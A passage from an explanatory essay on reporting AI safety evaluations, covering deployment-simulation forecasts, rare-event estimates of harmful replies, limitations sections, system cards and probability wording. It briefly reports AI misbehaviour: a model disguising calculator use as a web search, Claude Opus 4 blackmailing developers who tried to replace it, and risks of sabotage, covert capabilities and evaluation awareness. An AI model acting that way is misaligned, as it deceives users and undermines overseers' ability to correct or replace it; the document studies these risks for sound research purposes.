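Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but later measured a rate of 35.2. Overall, the forecasts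 for that model were no better than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue, although they were better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

The same project includes a carefully stated null result. Before looking at the traffic, Williams and colleagues committed to testing whether any new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies. Their audit found no new kind in a sample of about 700,000 replies. For a sample that size, the rule of three would have given a bound almost seven times lower. They accepted the weaker bound because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only after it appeared ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours, any of which it might miss.

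The claim depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model. The claim also doesn't cover business customers, software built on OpenAI's models or conversations with attached files. Readers can see all of this because the assumptions are written next to the number.

### "No significant difference" in a laboratory trial

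Null results from comparisons between groups need similar care. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS contrasted with a more alarming one. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence.

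Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, or raising it 2.6-fold, from about one person in 15 to about one in six. "No significant difference" means that the interval includes a ratio of 1, or no effect, but this interval also includes large effects.

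The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard formula suggests that raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 310 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

Researchers who want to claim that AI makes no important difference should first decide how large an increase would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. The interval in this trial extends to a 2.6-fold increase, so the trial supports the claim if only a tripling or more would matter, but not if a doubling would. The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", which the result supports only if an increase of that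 size is not substantial.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. They also warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users' skill with them keep improving. An accurate summary would be: "In 2025, AI did not clearly help novices finish this work, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate."

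### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some harms are too rare for any of these methods. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failures without waiting for them to happen.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a request on one attempt after refusing it on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it replied to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

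A machine grader made these judgements, and with so many replies, even a tiny error rate can produce many false failures. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as failures through those errors alone. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the grader made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's replies, but anyone who reports such a result should have people check the flagged replies.

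Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn these small probabilities into a forecast. For each request in a test, they estimate the probability *p* that it produces the harmful behaviour. They convert this to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Theory suggests that among the riskiest requests, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they draw a line through the ten highest scores and extend it. They can then use a test of 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 100,000 is to produce the behaviour, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

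When Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for the worst request against larger samples, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability. About a third were too low, the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these checks used the probability of one specific harmful sentence because it is easy to compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. The forecasts were extended by at most a factor of 1,000, which falls far short of covering the billions of requests that popular models receive. They also assumed that future requests will come from the same mix as the test, and attackers who search for the worst prompt will break that assumption.

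Later methods are meant to measure the small probabilities with less testing. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

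Small changes in wording can also change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. When another AI model reworded the requests without trying to get past any safeguards, one estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the altered copy, and keep shifting effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), describes a method that outsiders with no access to a model's workings can use to estimate the probability of severe behaviour from as few as 200 queries. So far they have applied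 it to replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves. They generate the prompts artificially, and they say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

These estimates are also hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where direct sampling would take too much computing to be practical. An author who publishes such an estimate should state how far it extends beyond what the team observed and which mix of requests it assumes.

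## Writing the limitations section and the system card

Warnings like these usually appear in a limitations section near the end of a paper. A typical one is "Our prompts may not represent all real-world use." That is true of almost every test, so readers learn nothing from it about the particular test in the paper.

A useful description of a limitation states which conclusion the limitation weakens, the direction and likely size of the error, and what evidence would settle the question. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl et al., 2012) argues that authors are often best placed to judge the direction of an error, because they ran the study and saw what went wrong. It says they should also give their reasoning, so that readers can disagree with it.

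Suppose the invented team's draft lists three generic limitations. The team could rewrite them using its own numbers and one small check of its grader.

| Generic limitation | Useful limitation |
|---|---|
| "Some of our prompts are similar to each other." | "We wrote our 520 prompts from 21 templates, so our upper bound of 6 failures in 1,000 is too low. It should be about 2% if prompts from the same template have weakly correlated outcomes (0.1), and 13% if they always have the same outcome. A test with 520 separate templates would settle this." |
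| "Automated grading can be unreliable." | "Our grader caught 40 of 50 replies that people had judged harmful. It may have missed harmful replies in our test too, which would raise the upper bound from 6 to about 7 in 1,000. Having people regrade all 520 replies would settle this." |
| "Our results may not generalise to all users." | "We sent each request once, so our result does not cover people who keep trying. Someone who repeats a request ten times could succeed up to about 6% of the time, and rewording would probably raise this by an amount we can't estimate. A test with repeated and reworded requests would settle this." |

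The 6% comes from compounding the original upper bound over ten attempts. The team has no data on rewording, and says so.

Estimating the size of each error also shows the team which limitation matters most. The shared templates could raise the upper bound more than twentyfold, while the grader's mistakes would raise it by about a quarter. If the abstract has room for only one limitation, it should be the templates. Researchers often have trouble with this choice. For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed or surveyed 30 people in and around machine learning, and one said that colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" of limitations.

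Smith and colleagues developed a worksheet to help authors find limitations. Authors start with the sources of limitations, such as a lack of time, a failed experiment or a decision the team made. They then consider what they could have done differently and what each kind of reader needs to know. When participants started from a list of common types of limitations instead, they fixated on the examples.

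The biosecurity organisation SecureBio let a limitation affect its conclusion in a report on recent OpenAI models. It had not systematically tried to jailbreak the models, so it was uncertain whether their safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. Partly for that reason, it concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical biosecurity consideration.

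### Where the limits belong

Some of Smith and colleagues' participants were unsure whether to put limitations in a separate section or spread them through the paper. The most important limitations should appear in both places, because many readers never reach the end.

The title can state the scope. "Replies to 520 blunt English requests for harmful help" is dull but harder to misread than "A language model that resists misuse". For the abstract, Puhan and colleagues suggest ending the results part with one sentence on the main one or two limitations, and writing a conclusion that reflects how serious they are. The invented team could write, "Because our prompts came from only 21 templates, the upper bound could be as high as 13%."

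A chart's caption or axis should state the limits of the result, since people copy charts without the surrounding text. The team's caption should give the number of prompts, the upper bound and the words "one attempt each, in English". That leaves room in the limitations section for the calculations and for lesser problems, such as those with the grader.

### The rules authors face

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a sentence or two of justification, and the answers appear with the published paper.

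The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. According to the guidelines, authors should include important assumptions and limitations there, and match their claims to how far the results can be expected to generalise. The guidelines also include a warning that reviewers will look unfavourably on a "no" answer.

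The second question is whether the paper discusses its limitations. "N/A" means the paper has none, and "no" means it has some but does not discuss them. The guidelines tell authors to point out strong assumptions, consider what would happen if these failed, and say if they used only a few datasets or runs. The guidelines acknowledge that authors may fear rejection for complete honesty, but suggest that it might be worse if reviewers found the limitations themselves. They also state, "Reviewers will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations."

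ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing, requires a section titled "Limitations" and does not count it towards the page limit. That helps with the lack of space that several of Smith and colleagues' participants complained about. However, neither the ACL nor the NeurIPS rules guarantee a good limitations section. The invented team could truthfully answer "yes" to the second NeurIPS question with its three generic sentences.

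### How often authors admit limitations

Medical researchers have studied the reporting of limitations for longer than computer scientists have. Puhan and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Ioannidis, who ran a keyword search on 400 papers from leading journals. Only 17% used a word referring to limitations, and none discussed how a limitation could affect the conclusion.

A keyword search misses limitations that authors describe in other words. In *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) had pairs of reviewers read 300 papers published in 30 medical journals in 2007. They found that 27% acknowledged no limitations, while the rest acknowledged a median of three. Only 5% mentioned one in the abstract. Of the papers that acknowledged limitations, 84% did not temper their conclusions to reflect them, so readers had to work out for themselves how the limitations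 affected the conclusions.

The closest study in AI covers language processing. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label the contents of 16,067 limitations sections from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Before EMNLP made the section mandatory in 2022, fewer than 10% of papers had one. That year 97.8% of EMNLP papers included it, and by 2025 all of them did.

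It is less clear that the sections became more useful. In the EMNLP papers of 2025, the median section had 139 words and the average one covered three types of limitation, which leaves fewer than 50 words for each. Authors also tend to soften limitations with more positive statements. Excluding cases where another limitation comes next, a mention of future work follows a limitation 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the order were random. Statements of strong results also come just before limitations more often than chance would predict. Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that one can't infer the authors' intentions from these patterns.

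Some limitations sections state no limitations. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 papers like this from 2025, including some that mentioned an untested case only as future work. *LimGen* (2024) reports a similar habit in a manual reading of 60 papers. In more than half of those papers, readers could not easily have worked out the stated limitation from the rest of the text, which is a good reason for authors to write it down.

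Both large surveys also found differences between industry papers and others. Ter Riet and colleagues found that industry-supported papers acknowledged 0.65 fewer limitations on average, after adjusting for study quality, sample size and other factors. In language processing, 57% of papers written entirely within large companies mentioned a limit on scope, compared with 64% of papers with no large-company authors. The second comparison is unadjusted, and neither survey explains the difference. It may still matter for system cards, because most come from companies and they don't have to pass journal peer review.

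### Scores without an argument

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives an example of a claim a company might publish: "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation." Such claims typically come with a vague description of the method and rest on tests run only by the company's own staff.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that companies were publishing scores and conclusions without explaining how they got from one to the other. One of his examples is OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which gives results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of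 meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but were not there yet. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what score would have changed it.

Another example is Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind said that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

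*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) later added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is unfair to the experts on one virology test because they took a harder version.

None of this shows that either model was dangerous. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high thresholds by arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a high score may be weak evidence of real usefulness. That could be right, but a company relying on this argument should say so and explain what stronger evidence would look like. Stein-Perlman mainly wants companies to publish their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds.

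He also criticises weak elicitation, which outsiders usually can't assess. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Before comparing a score with anything, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model was given.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test:

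- **Relevance to a threat:** the threat model, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
- **Test design and grading:** the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and checks on the graders.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques used to draw out its ability.
- **Performance:** representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
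- **Comparison:** how people scored and who they were, or another baseline and the reason for using it.
- **Interpretation:** how the evidence supports the conclusion, what would have falsified it, what the developer expects from models in the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

The STREAM standard overlaps with Kaur's template but calls for more detail on how the developer reached its verdict. The developer can leave out details that could help an attacker, show them to an independent body instead, and publish that body's statement. STREAM scores are based only on the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough account of a poor test.

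Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and invited the companies to dispute their judgements. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion partly or fully, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's practices. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Omitting an example question is hard to defend on security grounds, since the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, recommends including one with any hazardous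 details removed.

Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI used a format in which models pick one correct answer. When the test's makers asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format it used but did not warn that an easier format might hide a difference. The test's makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

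The comparison covers three reports from spring 2025, all of which predate the standard. Reed and colleagues accept that others might score some items differently, and they have the impression that reports have become more detailed.

### What the reports of 2026 have fixed

Anthropic's recent documents do some of what Stein-Perlman asked for. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives reasons for its verdicts on novel weapons and AI research. On AI research, it says its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

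The executive summary also includes unflattering results. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared when tested as a software agent. Anthropic explains in the same paragraph that it ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in the product, so the limitation appears beside the result it affects.

The verdict on novel weapons relies partly on the comparison with Mythos 5.1, so any mistake about that model could carry over to the verdict. Stein-Perlman objected to similar reasoning in 2025, when Anthropic pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. A model can be weaker than another and still be dangerous. Anthropic's newer argument is better because it doesn't rest on the comparison alone.

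Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Another is headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Both headings give the direction of the possible error, and readers can match the first limitation to the claim it weakens.

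Outsiders still have trouble checking and comparing such documents. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) says that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are structured, but a claim such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" would be hard to prove wrong. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that companies often run different tests, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

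### Is candour punished?

More than half of the participants in Smith and colleagues' study feared that disclosing limitations would make their papers more likely to be rejected. One did not want to give reviewers "fuel", and two said their advisers had told them they listed too many limitations. This fear clearly affects what people write, but it isn't evidence of how reviewers behave.

*Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports of medical trials. The average number of sentences acknowledging limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that had none, 63 gained at least one, while only 8 of the other 244 lost all of theirs. This suggests that reviewers and editors ask for more discussion of limitations much more often than they have it removed.

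The evidence has two weaknesses. After adjustment for features of the journals and authors, the average increase fell to 0.62 sentences, with an interval that included zero. The study also covered only published papers, so it could not have detected whether journals rejected the frankest manuscripts. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations, but reviewers may not follow this guidance. Mandatory sections give authors firmer protection, because a paper can't stand out for having a limitations section when every paper has one.

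Companies have more reason to worry. Elicitation details can be commercially valuable, although STREAM lets a developer keep them from rivals if an independent body checks them. Criticism is harder to avoid. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 briefly described the model blackmailing developers who tried to replace it, and the finding attracted so much attention that Stein-Perlman presumed the company was surprised. Anthropic later published a fuller account.

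Reed and colleagues' own method shows how companies can benefit from publishing little. They chose three of the most detailed reports available and left out some other companies because those had published no report for their flagship models, or too little to assess. Future reviewers could remove that advantage by including those companies and marking every missing item as a failure.

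## Stating how confident the authors are

A good limitations section describes what could be wrong with a result, but an official also needs to know what the authors believe after accounting for those problems. Authors often write something like "the risk is very low", which can fail to distinguish between the probability of harm, their confidence in that estimate, and the quality of the evidence behind it.

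Suppose two engineers each put the chance of a serious accident next year at 2%. The first is assessing a type of machine with decades of accident records, and the second is assessing a machine that nobody has operated yet. One surprising finding could move the second engineer's estimate to 20%, but would hardly affect the first engineer's. The first engineer can therefore be more confident, even though both gave the same probability. Confidence usually follows the quality of the evidence, but it may not match the evidence when authors are overconfident or know things they haven't published.

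Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains an example of low risk with low confidence. Anthropic rated three kinds of catastrophic risk from its models "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. It rated the fourth, that a moderately resourced team would use a model to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic gave a low rating because it judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not help much with such a project. Some tests supported this judgment. In one trial, experts with doctorates planned the reconstruction of a difficult virus with the model's help. Their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the ability. Other tests were harder to interpret. On questions about creative biological engineering, the model scored 0.60,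 compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates, but Anthropic didn't know what score would indicate danger. It also had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, and shortening the rating to "low risk" leaves out both uncertainties.

An estimate can also be right when the evidence given for it is inadequate. In its May review of the same report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In a review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed with the rating but called several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

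### Three scales for likelihood

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before AI developers did. In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and although they had all agreed on the phrase, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

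Kent and a colleague drew up a table of five terms with percentages. Their first attempt had 11 terms, but they decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible", without an adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Kent met so much resistance that he gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the table. The problem was not limited to one board. Wark's survey of what such terms meant, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

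US intelligence agencies now have to use a fixed scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets the agencies' rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains it.

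| Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
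| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, so an author who borrows one of these terms should name the scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". All three scales are too coarse at the low end to describe the risk of a catastrophe. An author could correctly use the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" for a one-in-200 chance of disaster or for one in ten million.

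### Two ways to express confidence

ODNI requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgements, including how confident they are in the basis for each one. To avoid confusion, it forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." But ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, and a research paper from National Intelligence University attributes agencies' inconsistent use of the term to this lack of definitions.

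IPCC authors base their confidence on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Better evidence and more agreement lead to higher confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", but they have no formula for combining the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these confidence levels are not probabilities, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

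IPCC authors should give the likelihood of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the estimate. If Anthropic had followed this rule, it might have given no likelihood for new weapons and reported only that the evidence was limited. Unlike a climate panel, a company deciding whether to release a model has to act on some estimate, so "low, but with substantial uncertainty" is a reasonable alternative.

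### How readers interpret the IPCC's words

A defined scale is of little use if readers interpret its words differently. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have run several experiments on how people interpret such words in sentences from IPCC reports. In the largest, published in 2014, they surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences such as one calling it "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent, then gave the probability they thought each sentence conveyed. Some saw only the IPCC's words, while others also saw the numerical range beside each term.

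The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. According to Fordham University, only a small minority of participants gave an answer in that range, and the vast majority took the phrase to mean around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, across all the terms, only 27% of people interpreted the wording as the IPCC intended. They tended to underestimate the high probabilities and overestimate the low ones, so their answers were too close to 50%.

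Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of correct interpretations to 40%, and doubled it for the most extreme terms, though most interpretations were still wrong. The change would take little work, since the IPCC already has the numbers and, as Verma, Howgego and Padma point out, typically puts them in a separate appendix. One of the researchers said that people let their opinions colour their perceptions, so some participants may have understood the sentence and disagreed with it.

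If readers of AI reports make the same error, they will take "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the authors intended, and will be too worried rather than too confident. But the experiment was about climate, and it did not test "very low risk". Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so the result may not apply to catastrophes.

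### What "very low" means in AI safety documents

The 2026 International AI Safety Report expresses much of its uncertainty in ordinary words. It calls the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it also cautions that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. The second statement is useful because it reveals a disagreement that a consensus phrase would have hidden. Numbers would make it more useful, since readers can't tell whether the experts' estimates run from 1% to 5% or from 1% to 90%.

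Anthropic's risk ratings show which risks are higher, but not by how much. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". In April 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low" too, but higher than for previous models. By August the rating had risen to "low", but readers can't tell from this whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

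The February report defines some of its other terms. It distinguishes "marginal" risk, which Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers, from "absolute" risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. It also gives a numerical example of the harm it had in mind for sabotage, a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But its summary gives no percentages for "low" or "very low", whereas ODNI and the IPCC both define their likelihood words numerically.

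Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's claims about its models still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader of the news story would not know that the rating rose because Anthropic was less confident.

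Anthropic had a sound reason to combine the two. Mowshowitz reports that it defined risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, and doubt about an argument increases expected harm. Suppose a company's argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 100. The overall chance is then:

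0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

This is about one in 900, or 11 times the figure from the argument alone. If the doubt rises to 20%, the overall chance nearly doubles to about one in 480, although the figure from the argument alone is still one in 10,000.

Decision-makers need both the combined figure and its two parts, because better evidence can reduce doubt about the argument, while a danger that the argument identifies requires better safeguards. Anthropic stated its confidence separately from its verdict on automated research. It said in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, and added, "we are less confident in this assessment", as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

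### The case against numbers

Kent called the opponents of his table "poets", and one of them accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The objection is stronger for AI catastrophes than for most subjects, because there is no record of past cases to count. If a developer writes "0.3%", readers will assume that someone calculated it, and they can repeat the number without its basis as easily as they can repeat the "0.0%" in the invented system card.

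A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, also raises a practical objection to the ICD 203 scale, calling it "restrictive and cumbersome". The writer recalls sitting through debates about whether something was likely or very likely, when the customer needed to know only that it was likely.

The 1951 estimate is the best reply to both objections. The phrase "serious possibility" let the board approve a sentence without discovering that its members disagreed about whether an attack was likely. Writing down their odds would have exposed the disagreement before publication. Authors can avoid false precision by giving a range. "Between one in 1,000 and one in 20" is vague, but readers can see how vague it is, unlike "low". Words can also suggest things authors don't intend. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) describes a survey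 of more than 4,000 UK residents in which some of the IPCC's terms made scientists seem divided.

A range can still hide disagreement. "20% to 80%" might mean that every author is unsure, or that some are confident in a low figure and others in a high one. In the second case, an average of 50% might represent nobody's view. Authors therefore need to report dissent separately from the range.

When a decision depends on the odds and the authors can defend at least an order-of-magnitude estimate, they should print a numerical range beside a probability word such as "likely", as Budescu's results suggest. If they can't defend even that, they should say they can't estimate the odds and explain why.

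### A statement in four parts

The invented team could use the following procedure to tell the official how likely it is that the released model fails on more than 1 in 100 blunt requests:

1. Give a range. Each member first writes down a probability alone, because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.
2. State the basis for the range in a separate sentence, including how much of it is judgement.
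3. Report any dissent, with the reason for it, instead of averaging it away.
4. Say what would move the estimate. ODNI asks analysts to identify such indicators where appropriate, and to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

The team might then write:

> We think there is a 10–20% chance that the released model gives usable instructions in reply to more than 1 in 100 blunt English requests. Our only evidence is one test of a near-final version, which had no failures on 520 prompts from only 21 templates, so this range is largely judgement. One of our five members puts the chance at 40%, because the last round of training may have weakened the model's refusals. If the released version were tested with 520 separate templates, no failures would bring all of us below 5%, and ten failures would take us above 50%.

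## Setting out a bounded safety argument

The invented team's four-part statement covers one kind of failure in one model. An official who has to approve a release also needs to see how findings like this together support the conclusion that the system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and that engineers are meant to maintain a case from the start of a system's development until they retire the system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) works out how developers could write one for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

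A system card can list dozens of test results without showing which matter. In a safety case, each result supports a particular claim, so a reader who stops believing a result can see which conclusions depend on it.

### A small example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. The example below is a much smaller version of their template.

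Suppose the invented team's company wants to release a small coding assistant and says the assistant "can't give serious help with cyberattacks". (This claim would be implausible for leading models, which are now too good at hacking.) The company first has to define "serious". Goemans and colleagues count help as serious if it raises an attacker to a higher tier of skill, for example from someone with no technical training to a cybersecurity apprentice.

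| Part of the case | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing version 1.0 in this setting does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks |
| Setting | Chat on the company's own website, with no tools, until 30 June |
| Sub-claim A | For known kinds of attack, the assistant does not lift a non-expert to the level of an apprentice |
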